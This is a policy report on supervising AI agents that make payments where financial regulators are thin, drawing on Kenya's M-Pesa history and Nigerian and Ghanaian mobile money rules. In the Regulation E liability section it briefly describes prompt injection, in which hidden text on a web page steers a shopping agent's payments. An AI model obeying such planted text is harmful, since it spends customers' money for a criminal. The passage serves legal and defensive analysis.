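# Regulating AI payment agents where financial supervisors have few resources

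## How AI agents make payments, and what thin supervision means

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps with little human input. Some can now shop and pay. The customer gives the agent one instruction in advance, called a mandate, which states the goal, what the agent may pay for, the maximum amount and how long the permission lasts. The agent then chooses the goods, the seller and when to buy, and starts the payment. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes several early services of this kind, including Amazon's "Buy for Me", which completes purchases for customers on other companies' websites. India is preparing tools that would let AI agents pay through UPI, its national instant payment system.

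In many countries the central bank decides whether a new payment service may operate, and then supervises it. Many central banks in poorer countries do this with few specialist staff, alongside data protection authorities that are only a few years old. Some have faced a similar choice with mobile money, electronic value that people hold and send by phone, usually issued by a telecoms company instead of a bank. Kenya's central bank let the best-known service, M-Pesa, start in 2007 and wrote formal rules later. In this approach, which regulators often call "test and learn", the authority lets a service operate under conditions and monitoring, and writes binding rules once it knows the risks better.

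Whether that would work for AI agents depends a good deal on how they make payments and how much of the process a small supervisor can see.

### One payment, step by step

A customer might tell an AI agent to keep groceries under $60 a week. Davidovic and Tourpe divide what happens next into three layers. They present this as a principle of good design and do not claim that every existing system follows it.

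The first layer is intent and orchestration, where the AI model turns the customer's request into a plan. It searches shops, compares prices, fills a basket and perhaps exchanges messages with a shop's own AI agent. No money moves at this stage. The model produces a proposal that other computers can read, such as a payment of $23.40 to a named shop for a listed basket.

The second layer, control and authorisation, consists of fixed rules. The system compares the proposal with the mandate, which the customer approved in advance. It checks whether the customer appointed this AI agent, whether the mandate covers this kind of shop, and whether the payment would push the week's total above $60. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is one standard for writing mandates so that other firms can verify them cryptographically. The bank or payment company runs its usual checks at the same time, including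 fraud rules, sanctions lists and limits on how many payments can leave an account in a short period. If a check fails, the system refuses the proposal or sends it back to the AI agent for revision.

The third layer is settlement, where a card network, an instant payment system or the central bank's large-value system carries out the instruction exactly as it arrives. Once the transfer is legally final, the customer can get the money back only through a refund or a successful dispute.

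The AI model is kept out of the second and third layers because of how it produces answers. A large language model generates text by drawing each fragment from a set of probabilities, so the same request can lead to one basket on Monday and a different basket, from a different shop, on Tuesday. Developers can make the output more predictable by lowering a setting called temperature, and in finance they usually do. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that this still falls short of following a rule, because nobody can guarantee that the model will reproduce a given decision or explain it in terms a court could use. Models also sometimes invent plausible falsehoods. Payment systems, by contrast, depend on applying the same rules to the same instruction every time, giving a yes-or-no answer, and letting an auditor retrace it afterwards.

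The second layer can only enforce the terms written in the mandate. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade body for US retail banks, gives the example of an AI agent that buys 500 apples when the customer wanted 5. An order that large would probably exceed a $60 limit, and the rules would stop the payment. But an order for 50 might stay within the limit, and if the shop was of the right kind and the mandate was in force, the payment would pass every check. The rules can test the amount, payee and date, but not whether the customer wanted 50 apples.

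### Authorised, unauthorised, and the space between

When a customer disputes a payment, who bears the loss usually depends in law on whether the customer authorised it. If they did, they normally bear the loss and have to take the matter up with the seller. If somebody else made the payment without permission, it is unauthorised, and in many countries the bank or payment provider has to refund most or all of it.

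An AI agent's payment fits this division badly. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, most legal regimes require a payment order to trace back to an instruction from the account holder or someone legally entitled to act for them. The grocery customer gave no instruction for the $23.40, only the mandate, an authorisation that the Consumer Bankers Association describes as "prospective and conditional". Davidovic and Tourpe call this mismatch an "instruction gap". They expect it to burden account holders with unexpected payments and payment providers with disputes.

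US law is a useful example because its rules on unauthorized payments are unusually detailed. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover most electronic payments from consumer accounts. Under the text of Regulation E in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it.

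Customers who fall within that definition have strong protection. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out how much they can lose. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss can lose at most $50. A customer who reports later can lose up to $500. If the customer says nothing for more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised payment, they can lose everything taken after those 60 days, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented it. The bank cannot charge more because the customer was careless, for example by writing the PIN on the card. The bank must also prove that a payment was authorised.

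There is an exception for customers who hand over access themselves. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency responsible for Regulation E, sets it out in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*. If a customer gives someone, such as a relative or co-worker, a card or code and permission to make payments, and that person exceeds the permission, the customer is "fully liable" until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make payments. For example, a customer who lends a cousin a card to buy $60 of groceries is liable for the full amount if the cousin spends $600. If a pickpocket had spent the same $600 and the customer had called the bank the next day, the customer would have lost $50.

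The Consumer Bankers Association considers it "unclear, at best" whether the exception applies when an AI agent takes the cousin's place. The CFPB's wording concerns a "person", which software is not, though a court might treat the company that runs it as the person. It is also uncertain whether the customer has handed over an access device. Some payment firms now issue the AI agent a token that can start a payment without exposing the card details. Regulation E defines an access device as a card, code "or other means of access", which may well be broad enough to include a token. There is also a requirement that the consumer receive no benefit, and a customer who now has fifty apples has arguably received one.

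Hijacking makes matters worse. The CFPB treats a payment as unauthorised if the person who made it got the access device from the customer through fraud or robbery. But a criminal can also plant hidden text on a web page that an AI agent will read and obey, a technique known as prompt injection. That criminal takes nothing from the customer. The customer connected the software willingly, and the criminal merely steers it. The bankers' association asks what should happen when someone compromises an AI agent and leaves the question open. (Its members have a stake in the answer, since banks pay wherever the exception does not apply.)

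In practice, card networks go beyond US law by promising customers zero liability for unauthorised payments. An AI agent looking for the cheapest way to pay may choose a route without that promise. In a country with no equivalent of Regulation E, the starting point for liability is likely to be the provider's own terms.

### What a payment supervisor does

A payment supervisor's job is to check that the second layer exists, that it works, and that customers get their money back when it fails. Supervisors do this by licensing firms, collecting their regulatory returns, inspecting them and imposing sanctions. Supervisory capacity means the staff, skills, data, legal powers and money to do these things.

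Licensing happens before a firm opens. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) explains that international standards for banks call for an assessment of ownership, governance, business plan, internal controls, risk management and projected finances. Payment licences usually involve a shorter version of the same list. Supervisors need lawyers and analysts who can write a refusal that withstands a challenge. For an AI agent, they also need someone who can read a system design and tell whether the spending limit is set in fixed rules or only in the instructions given to the model.

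Returns are the figures that firms file regularly, such as payment volumes, fraud losses and complaints. The supervisor needs the legal power to demand them and the systems and staff to interpret them. Three specialists at the Inter-American Development Bank, writing in the Cambridge report about supervisors' own use of AI, stress that this power must extend beyond balance sheets and income statements. If a return combines payments started by customers with those started by AI agents, the supervisor can learn nothing from it about the agents' payments specifically.

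In an inspection, staff examine files and test whether controls work as the firm describes. If an inspector repeats an instruction to ordinary payment software, the result should be the same. An AI agent may produce a different basket the second time, so the inspector depends on the firm's records of mandates, proposals and refusals. The firm will have chosen which records to keep, unless its licence conditions specified them.

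Sanctions range from a warning to the loss of a licence. Imposing them requires evidence, clear legal powers, money for litigation, and an authority willing to interrupt a service that people rely on. The authority also needs a firm it can act against, and the company that built the AI agent may not hold a licence in the country.

### How thin the capacity is

The broadest recent evidence comes from the survey behind the Cambridge report. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 130 financial authorities responded, 79 of them in emerging and developing economies. Of the roughly 120 that answered the relevant question, 24% collect data on how far the financial industry has adopted AI. Another 34% plan to within two years and 43% do not. (A second 24% in the same report is the share of regulators that use no foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models, in their own work. The two are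 easy to mix up.)

Counting which firms use AI is a basic task, and far fewer authorities collect data that is harder to gather. Only 9% collect data on AI-driven fraud and disinformation. None of the eight kinds of data the survey listed concerned payments started by AI agents. Of the financial firms surveyed, 52% were at least piloting AI agents for some purpose, though the industry's overall AI use leaned towards internal work such as process automation. Participation was voluntary, and authorities interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, so the true share collecting data may well be lower than 24%.

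That percentage covers rich and poor countries together. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's separate figures, 10% of regulators in emerging and developing economies report advanced use of AI in their own work, against 33% in advanced economies. Summarising a study for the G20 in the same report, World Bank staff say that many authorities in emerging and developing economies have limited capacity to monitor AI in the firms they supervise. These authorities often have fragmented data and old computer systems. Many authorities in Africa said that hiring and keeping skilled people was a particularly acute problem.

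CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* adds detail on the causes. CGAP, a research and policy group housed at the World Bank, draws on a 2025 survey about supervisory technology, meaning the software that authorities use to do their own work. In emerging and developing economies 60% of authorities worried about inadequate budgets for it, against 36% in advanced economies, and about four in ten named a lack of in-house IT capacity or data skills as a barrier. Some 53% used such technology at all, compared with 85% in advanced economies. (CGAP's own summary attaches these last two figures to AI-powered tools, but its main text gives them for supervisory technology of every kind.)

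It is debatable how much a shortage of AI tools matters. CGAP reports that none of the 17 African authorities in a World Bank survey had deployed AI tools in core supervision, but an inspector can read a firm's logs without them. Tool use can also change fast. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* found that about three quarters of 35 institutions used AI for supervision in 2026, up from about a quarter in the previous year's benchmark. The most common use was summarising.

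More worryingly, CGAP found that most authorities in emerging and developing economies have adopted risk-based supervision, which means spending scarce staff time where harm is most likely, but only a few have fully put it into practice. An authority with a handful of payment specialists needs to set priorities this way more than a large one does, and software will not do that for it.

Data protection is often no more developed than financial supervision. An AI agent that buys groceries needs access to payment credentials and learns a household's habits. The World Bank's *From data to inference*, which deals with central banks' own use of AI, describes developing economies expanding digital payments while they are still developing data protection, oversight and means of redress. A customer with a complaint about an AI agent could therefore have to deal with both a financial supervisor and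 a data protection authority that lack the staff to investigate it.

### Mobile money as the precedent

Many of these same authorities had even less information to work with when mobile money arrived. A customer registers a phone number and hands banknotes to a cash agent, a shopkeeper or other person who exchanges cash for mobile money on a provider's behalf. The money then appears on the customer's phone. To send it, the customer chooses a recipient, enters an amount and confirms with a PIN. The recipient can exchange it for banknotes at another cash agent.

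Cash agents have little in common with AI agents except the name. A cash agent has a name and a shop that an inspector can visit. More important for the law, a mobile money customer approves each transfer as it happens, so every payment has its own instruction. Regulators who let mobile money start without a rulebook had to worry about fraud, lost deposits and misused data, but they did not have to decide who bears the loss when software stays within its mandate and still buys the wrong thing.

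Small authorities had to decide how long a mobile money service could run with only conditions and monitoring in place, and whether they would notice trouble in time to act. Their record differs from country to country. It can show which problems they caught early, which ones harmed customers first, and how much of the outcome depended on features of mobile money that AI agents lack.

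## How Kenya permitted M-Pesa first and regulated it later

M-Pesa began as a British aid project. In 2004 the UK's Department for International Development gave about £1 million to Vodafone, the British mobile company, to test whether Kenyans could repay small loans by phone. According to *M-Pesa and the Role of the Entrepreneurial State in a Cashless Technology* (Rouse, Bátiz-Lazo and Carbó-Valverde, 2023), borrowers in the pilot also used the system to send money to each other. Vodafone and Safaricom, the Kenyan operator in which it held a 40% stake, then built the commercial service around that use. There was plenty of demand, as only 19% of Kenyans had a bank account in 2006, and people sending money within the country most often did so through a relative, a friend or a bus company.

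The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010) is the fullest account of what the Central Bank of Kenya did next. Consultants wrote this case study for the alliance, a network of central banks and other policymakers, and worked closely with the Central Bank of Kenya. They had good access to the officials and their reasoning, but little incentive to look for mistakes.

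### Six months of questions

Safaricom approached the central bank in August 2006 and demonstrated a prototype. After seeing it, officials from the bank supervision, payments, research and legal departments worried that M-Pesa might count as banking, that criminals might use it to launder money, and that the technology might fail. In September they asked for more information, and in December Safaricom sent a detailed plan for controlling the risks.

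Around the same time, Consult Hyperion, an electronic payments company, tested the encryption on the SIM card, the security hardware on the servers and the live backup. It also checked that the system could report every transaction, individually and in bulk, so that the central bank could later ask for accurate figures. M-Pesa passed every test. But according to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, Consult Hyperion had also developed the M-Pesa software, so it was assessing its own work. (Rouse and colleagues name Sagentia of Cambridge as the developer, but both firms may have been involved.) The case study mentions no independent test.

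The central bank asked its in-house lawyer whether M-Pesa was banking under Kenya's Banking Act. The Act defined banking business as accepting deposits repayable on demand or after a set period, running current accounts with cheques, and lending or investing customers' money at the bank's own risk. In January 2007 the lawyer concluded that M-Pesa was not banking.

- Customers kept control of their money, and nobody extended credit. A cash agent had to pay for electronic value before serving anyone. When a customer handed over KSh 1,000, the cash agent kept the notes and sent the customer KSh 1,000 of value it had already bought, so the customer did not have to trust the shopkeeper to pass the notes on.
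- Safaricom would not lend the money out or spend it on its own business.
- Customers would earn no interest on their balances, and Safaricom would earn none on the pooled money.

The argument about control looks the weakest. A customer could turn electronic value back into banknotes at any time, so the value resembled a deposit repayable on demand. CGAP later described taking money from the public, even just to make payments, as "uncomfortably close to accepting public deposits". But the Act joined the three parts of its definition with "and", so a service that lent nothing fell outside the definition because it did not meet the last part. Rouse and colleagues also treat the absence of lending as the main reason the definition did not apply.

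It was still unclear whether Safaricom needed some other permission. The central bank had a general power to promote efficient payment systems, but nobody had tested whether that power covered companies that were not banks. Officials had drafted a payments law, but parliament gave it low priority. The officials would have been content to tell Safaricom that the law would apply to M-Pesa once it passed. Safaricom, with Vodafone's investment at stake, pressed for a firmer assurance.

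In February 2007 the acting governor issued a letter of no objection, a regulator's written statement that it will not stop a service for which no licence exists. It set four conditions. Safaricom had to:

- take appropriate measures to protect customers against fraud, loss of money, loss of privacy and poor service;
- guard adequately against money laundering;
- keep proper records and give them to the authorities in whatever format they required;
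- obey existing laws in its dealings with cash agents and customers.

The conditions set no figures for what counted as "appropriate" or "adequate". A company with a valuable brand and a multinational parent had its own reasons to interpret these words strictly, and Vodafone did worry that a money-laundering scandal would damage its reputation. A less careful company could have met the same conditions on paper while doing much less. M-Pesa opened to the public in March 2007, and the ministers of finance and communications attended the launch.

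### What the central bank relied on

The most important safeguard was the trust account, a bank account that holds customers' money apart from the provider's own. Trustees oversaw it, every withdrawal needed authorisation, and the balance had to exactly match the electronic value that customers and cash agents held. Njuguna Ndung'u, who became governor of the central bank in 2007, wrote in his slides for a conference at Cambridge, *Regulation and Innovation* (Ndung'u, 2018), that the central bank used trust law because it had no payments law. He called the approach "test and learn".

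The trust suited an authority with limited powers because it kept Safaricom away from the money without a new statute or a large inspection team. But it could not protect customers if the bank holding the account failed. In early 2009 the central bank said the money was in one of Kenya's leading commercial banks.

Limits on payments kept individual losses small. A customer could send at most KSh 35,000 (about $450) at a time and KSh 50,000 (about $650) a day. The average transfer was around $25 and customers made about two a month, so the limits probably inconvenienced few of them.

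Safaricom also filed monthly returns from June 2007, showing how many people used the service and how much they sent. Officials met the company regularly, and Safaricom sought approval before each expansion. The expansions in 2008 included bulk payments for salaries, accounts through which schools could collect fees, and a trial of transfers from the UK. In October it asked for approval to let customers buy goods. The central bank could therefore refuse a new feature before anyone depended on it, which is much easier than withdrawing it later.

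Meanwhile the service grew from 175,000 customers and 577 cash agents in June 2007 to 8.5 million customers and more than 12,000 cash agents by November 2009. After three years, CGAP counted 9.5 million customers in a country with 8.4 million bank accounts.

The small total value of M-Pesa payments reassured officials. In 2008, M-Pesa moved KSh 167 billion, less than 1% of the KSh 19,061 billion moved by the central bank's large-value payment system, which mostly handles transfers between banks and big companies. But M-Pesa handled far more payments, 62.7 million against about 298,000. Comparing the two systems by value is a sensible way to judge whether a failure would endanger the banking system, but a poor way to judge how many people would be unable to get at their money.

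### The audit of December 2008

In December 2008 John Michuki, who was by then finance minister, publicly told the central bank to audit M-Pesa. "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well," he said. (Rouse and colleagues write that the central bank ordered the audit, but a newspaper report from that week, which the case study reprints, has the minister giving the order.)

The banks had complained for months that Safaricom was doing banking business without a licence and that customers who lost money had no legal right to compensation. They wanted the central bank to freeze the mobile companies' financial services. They also pointed out that Safaricom used cash agents, which banks were not allowed to do, and that the banks' rural branches now had to stock extra banknotes for M-Pesa's agents to collect. The banks plainly wanted to hold back a competitor, but they were right about the unequal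 treatment. Kenya did not change the law to let banks use agents until 2009, and the detailed rules followed in 2010.

Zain, the second-largest mobile operator, accused the central bank of favouring Safaricom. Zain's first money transfer service had failed, and in October 2008 it had applied to launch another, called Zap. By December it had waited about two months, compared with six for Safaricom, so its complaint about delay was not strong. But Safaricom had faced no competition during its own wait, and it passed 4.5 million active customers while Zain was waiting. Zain also had no published criteria to guide its application, because the central bank had worked out its requirements for M-Pesa in private meetings.

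The central bank replied in January 2009 with a statement in the press that explained why M-Pesa was not banking, described the trust account and listed the risks the bank monitored. The bank was in effect reviewing its own decision. Gerald Nyaoma, who led the response, had been director of bank supervision when M-Pesa launched. According to the case study, the governor wanted a response that would protect the bank's reputation.

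The episode still improved supervision. Officials commissioned an analysis of how much money customers left in their accounts, and for how long, because 21% of surveyed users said they stored money there. Reassuringly, only about 60,000 of 4 million accounts had been inactive for more than 30 days, and these held an average of KSh 1,468. (The case study converts this to about US$2, but at the exchange rate it uses elsewhere, the figure is about US$19.) Officials also began to compare M-Pesa's total value with that of the large-value system, and to request information on how Safaricom handled complaints.

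Complaints came surprisingly late, given that the letter's opening condition concerned fraud, lost money and poor service, and complaints are one of the cheapest ways to learn about all three. For 21 months the central bank had tracked the service's growth without regular information on customers' problems. It did have the September 2008 survey of more than 3,000 users, over 80% of whom were happy with M-Pesa. Users commonly reported that agents ran out of cash and occasionally reported attempted fraud, but a single survey could not detect types of fraud that began later.

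### Seven years to a payments law

In early 2010 the Alliance for Financial Inclusion expected Kenya to finish its rules on electronic payments that year, but they took much longer. Jackson Okoth reported in the Kenyan newspaper *The Standard* that the central bank had launched rules with effect from 3 February 2011, when mobile money already had an estimated 15.4 million customers. The rules required non-bank providers to hold at least KSh 10 million in capital and to deal with complaints within 60 days. It is unclear whether these rules were final, because a caption in the same article calls them a draft.

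The president assented to the *National Payment System Act* (Kenya Law, 2011) on 2 December 2011, but it did not take effect until 24 March 2014. From then on, running a payment service without authorisation was an offence punishable by up to three years in prison. The detailed rules, *The National Payment System Regulations, 2014* (Kenya's National Treasury, 2014), followed on 1 August, and existing providers had six months to comply. By then, M-Pesa had operated for more than seven years.

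| | Letter of 2007 and later practice | Regulations of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' money | Pooled trust account, with no lending | Trust fund never smaller than what customers are owed, spread across banks or government securities |
| Payment limits | KSh 35,000 per payment, KSh 50,000 a day | KSh 70,000 per payment, KSh 1 million loaded per month |
| Monthly reports | Volumes and use, with complaint handling added after the audit | Volumes, fraud, outages, security breaches and complaints |
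| Security checks | Consult Hyperion's assessments | Yearly audit by an independent firm |
| New features | Central bank's approval sought each time | 30 days' notice to the central bank |
| Complaints | General duty to protect customers | Resolution within 30 days, then appeal to the central bank |
| Cash agents | General duty to obey existing laws | No exclusive contracts; provider liable for cash agents' conduct within their contracts |

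Several of these rules turned existing practice into law. The strongest argument for permitting first and regulating later is that officials knew what to write about trust accounts because they had watched one work for seven years. But they didn't need that experience to see the value of a yearly independent audit and reports on fraud. The central bank could have asked for both in 2007, because the letter let it specify the records it wanted.

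The regulations also make the provider liable for payments made without the customer's knowledge. Its contract can exclude that liability if the provider proves that the customer was at fault or shows that the instruction appears to have come from the legitimate customer. The National Treasury was thinking of stolen phones and PINs, and the wording fits AI agents badly because a customer who has given an agent a mandate may not know about a particular payment.

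The general fine for breaking the regulations was at most KSh 1 million, roughly US$12,000, which was trivial for a company of Safaricom's size. The central bank could also revoke an authorisation, but closing M-Pesa would have harmed the customers the bank was trying to protect. Its more usable powers were to stop a provider from launching products or appointing cash agents, and to remove a trustee.

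### Whether M-Pesa made people better off

Supporters of Kenya's approach often cite access to finance. In a policy brief, Ndung'u reports that the share of Kenyans using formal financial services rose from 26.7% in 2006 to over 75% by 2016. But the definition includes money transfer services, so part of the increase is M-Pesa's own growth. It is harder to determine whether M-Pesa's customers became less poor.

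The best-known attempt to answer it is by the economists Suri and Jack, in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, published in the journal *Science* in 2016. They surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and returned to as many as they could find in four later rounds, the last in 2014. They could not simply compare people who used M-Pesa with people who did not, because users were richer and better educated to begin with. Instead they compared households according to how many cash agents had opened nearby. Their main calculation was:

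y = α + βΔA + φX + γ + ε

Here y is a household's outcome in 2014, such as consumption per person. ΔA is the change between 2008 and 2010 in the number of cash agents within a kilometre of the household's home, and β is the effect of one additional agent. X is the age and sex of the head of the household. γ captures whatever households in the same location share, where a location is a local administrative unit of about 3,000 households. α is a constant, and ε is the variation in outcomes that the other terms don't explain.

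Each additional cash agent was associated with 1.2% higher consumption per person, and with 3.1% higher consumption per person in households headed by women. The quarter of households with the largest increases gained at least six agents, while more than half gained none. In households headed by women, a gain of six agents was associated with 18.5% higher consumption and a 9.2 percentage point lower rate of extreme poverty, defined as less than $1.25 a day. The average rate of extreme poverty across the whole sample was 43.3%.

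Suri and Jack then scaled these results up to the country. They estimated that mobile money had lifted 194,000 households out of extreme poverty and led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main occupation. MIT News, from Suri's own university, described both figures as extrapolations. (The paper gives 194,000 as 2% of Kenyan households. It also says that the country has 5 million households, which would make it almost 4%.)

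The method assumes that cash agents did not open where people were about to become richer anyway. Suri and Jack argue that this assumption holds. The spread of cash agents up to 2010 was not systematically related to the characteristics of nearby households, and a household's consumption before M-Pesa's launch was not linked to the later growth in cash agents around it.

Paul Gubbins, in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, written a year after Suri and Jack's study, called their work strong and careful. He found one exception in its supplementary tables, which showed that cash agents had multiplied faster where more people already used bank accounts. He also stressed that the survey left out the far north and places without a cash agent in 2008, and later dropped Nairobi. Almost two thirds of the original households were urban, more than double the national share.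 Outside Nairobi, 35% of households had dropped out by 2014, which left about 1,600. Suri and Jack's checks suggest that these dropouts did not drive the results on poverty.

Gubbins points to a second calculation in the paper, which used the change in each household's consumption between 2008 and 2014 instead of its level in 2014. On that measure, extra cash agents had no significant effect overall. Consumption rose by 1.4% per cash agent in households headed by women and, if anything, fell slightly in those headed by men. Gubbins suggests that M-Pesa may have moved money from better-off households to more vulnerable ones. That would still be valuable, but it would not by itself make the country richer.

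Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere criticised the study much more harshly in 2019, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* They argue that it has no control group and gets cause and effect backwards, because cash agents set up where customers are wealthy. Neither charge is fully convincing. Households that gained no cash agents served as a comparison, although nearly all of them already had some access, so the study measures the effect of more access rather than of M-Pesa's existence. The critics also do not address the tests of cause and effect that used data from before the launch.

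Their argument about displacement is stronger. A woman who opens a vegetable stall with help from M-Pesa may take customers from a stall down the road. Suri and Jack did not measure such losses, and because they compared households within the same location, a neighbour's loss would have widened the measured gap and looked like a larger gain. The national estimates of 194,000 households and 185,000 women do not account for these losses.

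Bateman and colleagues add that many small businesses fail, citing a Kenyan survey in which almost 46% closed within a year. This matters less than it seems, because the 2014 survey would have recorded lower consumption in households whose businesses had already failed. Debt is a better objection, because consumption paid for with a loan still counts as consumption, and M-Pesa later became a channel for instant lending.

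The critics also question the study's funders, the Gates Foundation and Financial Sector Deepening Kenya, a trust that promotes financial services. They suggest that the results may have been what the funders wanted, but offer no evidence that anyone altered the data. Still, the favourable evidence on M-Pesa comes from a small group of organisations. The same Kenyan trust ran the 2008 customer survey, and the Gates Foundation also funded the Alliance for Financial Inclusion.

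Suri and Jack do not appear to have answered this critique directly. A columnist in Kenya's Business Daily defended the 194,000 figure against Bateman, arguing that the research had passed peer review and that no serious study had contradicted it. In an earlier exchange with other critics, Jack and Suri (2012) accepted that poor people had taken up M-Pesa more slowly than the rich, but said their data did not show that M-Pesa had left poor people behind or hurt them.

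The evidence is stronger for a more modest claim, that M-Pesa helped families through bad times. Suri and Jack found in 2014 that users received more money from more people after a shock such as an illness. *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poor Rural Households*, a World Bank working paper, cites several other studies with similar findings.

The evidence suggests that M-Pesa probably protected many vulnerable households, especially those headed by women. The figure of 194,000 is much less certain. None of these studies tests the regulatory approach, because they compare households with more and less access to M-Pesa under the same central bank. If Kenya had written its rules first, M-Pesa might have opened in 2010 and brought households the same benefits three years later, or the wait might have driven Vodafone away and left households with none of them. The case for permitting M-Pesa early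 depends on a judgement about which outcome was more likely.

### Cash agents, rival networks and market share

The central bank's early questions were about whether M-Pesa was safe. It paid less attention to what would happen to competition if M-Pesa succeeded.

A rival could copy the software fairly quickly, but its customers would also need somewhere nearby to deposit and withdraw cash. Safaricom had about 4,200 cash agents in September 2008, 23,000 in 2010 and 110,000 in 2014. According to Suri and Jack, the network did not open to other mobile companies and to banks until 2014. Regulations issued that August banned exclusive contracts, so one agent could serve several providers. Even then, an agent needed a separate contract for each provider and had to tie up money in advance to serve its customers. An agent has little reason to do that for a provider with few customers.

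Interoperability, which lets customers of one provider send money directly to customers of another, also came late. The 2014 regulations required providers to use systems "capable of becoming interoperable" but let them decide whether to connect. Safaricom had little to gain. People chose M-Pesa mainly because so many others used it, and a link would have let a rival's customers send money to the same people.

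One argument for leaving interoperability to the market is that a company may invest less in building a network if it expects to have to share it. Customers also hardly miss links between networks while nearly all of them use the same one. Rouse and colleagues note that the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, considers this market-led approach part of good regulation. But the GSMA represents the companies that would have to share, and a regulator that waits has to negotiate with a larger company. In June 2018, more than eleven years after M-Pesa's launch, Ndung'u listed interoperability and competition among the problems that still needed workable solutions.

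He also said that Kenya's market was not one of "dominance or monopoly". That is hard to accept, because M-Pesa had 98% of registered mobile money subscriptions in Kenya and 99% of the value of deposits in 2019, according to Rouse and colleagues. The Kenyan state had its own interest in Safaricom's success, since it owned 35% of the company.

Safaricom's dominance of mobile money was only partly the result of Kenya permitting M-Pesa before regulating it. The company already had about 75% of Kenya's mobile phone customers when the M-Pesa pilot began, and would have been a formidable competitor under any rules. But by 2019 its share of phone customers had fallen to 65%, while it still had almost all of the mobile money market. Phone customers had been able to switch to rivals in a way that most mobile money customers had not. The ban on exclusive contracts had been in force for five years by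 then, yet M-Pesa still had 85% of the country's mobile money cash agents. The ban might have achieved more in 2008, when M-Pesa had only about 4,200 cash agents for rivals to match.

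## How Nigeria, Ghana and Somalia treated mobile money

In Kenya, a telecoms company ran the mobile money service M-Pesa under a letter with four conditions, and by 2024 almost nine in ten adults had a mobile money account. Nigeria and Ghana wrote rules early and put banks in charge, while Somalia had no rules for mobile money until 2019. Mobile money did much worse in Nigeria than in Kenya, and for several years it did much worse in Ghana too. These results fit the explanation that M-Pesa spread mainly because of Kenya's regulatory approach. Somalia does not fit it, because mobile money largely replaced cash there.

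### Nigeria keeps telecoms companies from leading

Nigeria's rules call the company in charge of a mobile money service the "lead initiator". It holds the customers' money, keeps the accounts, recruits cash agents and answers to the central bank. Under a framework from the Central Bank of Nigeria (2021), a bank, a group of banks or another company with a central bank licence can take this role. Telecoms companies may supply the network but may not be the lead initiator. The framework continued a policy that had shaped Nigerian mobile money from its early years.

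The central bank said it excluded telecoms companies to keep full control of monetary policy. The concern had some basis, because a company that credited customers with electronic naira without first receiving the same amount in cash would in effect be creating money. But Kenya's trust account dealt with the same danger, so Nigeria did not need a ban. The ban also shielded the banks from a competitor, and TechCentral's *Nigeria to open the floodgates to mobile money* (2019) describes it as a policy that protected their turf.

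Few Nigerians used the mobile money services that banks and other licensed companies offered. Ibukun (2018), in *Mobile Phones Are Driving a Surge in Africa Bank Accounts*, reported that 5.6% of Nigerian adults used mobile money in 2017, while two-thirds of Kenyan adults had an account linked to their phone. Both figures come from the Global Findex, a World Bank survey with the same questions in each country.

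The telecoms industry blamed the rules for Nigeria's slow adoption of mobile money. In National Daily's *Mobile money*, Ikechukwu Nnamani, chairman of an association of telecoms companies, pointed to M-Pesa and argued that Nigerians would have adopted mobile money faster if telecoms companies had led it, because so many people were already their customers. His members stood to gain, but the argument is plausible, because a phone company already has thousands of small shops selling airtime that can become cash agents. The mobile money rules cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the share of Nigerian adults with any kind of account, including at a bank, fell by five percentage points between 2014 and 2017.

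TechCentral reported in January 2019 that 50 million Nigerian adults still had no bank account, and that the central bank was preparing rules to let telecoms companies and supermarket chains set up units to collect deposits and run savings accounts. These units are called payment service banks, and they can take deposits and move money but cannot lend. The central bank did not change its policy on mobile money, so the 2021 framework still bars telecoms companies from leading mobile money services, and a phone company that wanted to offer accounts had to own a payment service bank.

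Account ownership then rose from 39% of adults in 2017 to 63% in 2024. Companies outside telecoms also grew in this period. In *World Bank*, an article on the Findex results, Akintaro (2025) names OPay, PalmPay and Paga among the country's mobile money operators, which together handled 71.5 trillion naira in 2024. None of the three is a telecoms company, and they could have operated under the old rules, so at least part of Nigeria's late growth did not depend on the new licence that the telecoms industry had wanted.

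### Ghana writes rules, then replaces them

The Bank of Ghana issued its Branchless Banking Guidelines in 2008, a year after M-Pesa's launch. They let banks serve customers through shops and phones, with telecoms companies as partners. A "many-to-many" rule banned exclusive partnerships and required each bank to work with several telecoms companies, and each telecoms company with several banks. According to CGAP's *Ghana*, the central bank believed this would connect the most people, because all the banks and telecoms companies could serve each other's customers.

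Ghana's guidelines were an ambitious attempt to prevent the kind of closed network that Safaricom was building in Kenya, but they also gave each provider a reason to let others pay. A bank might spend heavily on advertising and sign up 10,000 people to a mobile money service, but its telecoms partner had to share that service with rival banks, which could benefit just as much without spending anything. The telecoms company, in turn, was expected to recruit cash agents and promote a product for which the banks held the legal responsibility. Four years after the guidelines came out, CGAP's *Unintentional Consequences* found three significant services, each with between 3 and 10 partner banks, in a market that had been slow to take off. It concluded that the guidelines had unintentionally distorted providers' incentives. An undated country profile, *Ghana*, puts the number of active users in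 2011 at only about 150,000.

Elly Ohene-Adu, who led the work on new rules at the Bank of Ghana, explained in GSMA's *Regulatory reform* that knowledge of mobile money's benefits and risks was low in 2008. This is good evidence for Kenya's approach, because officials who write rules before they have seen a service have to guess how companies will respond, and Ghana's officials guessed wrong. Yeboah takes a more favourable view in *Laying foundation for digital financial services*, crediting the 2008 guidelines with giving companies legal certainty and encouraging banks and telecoms companies to work together when most countries had no rules at all.

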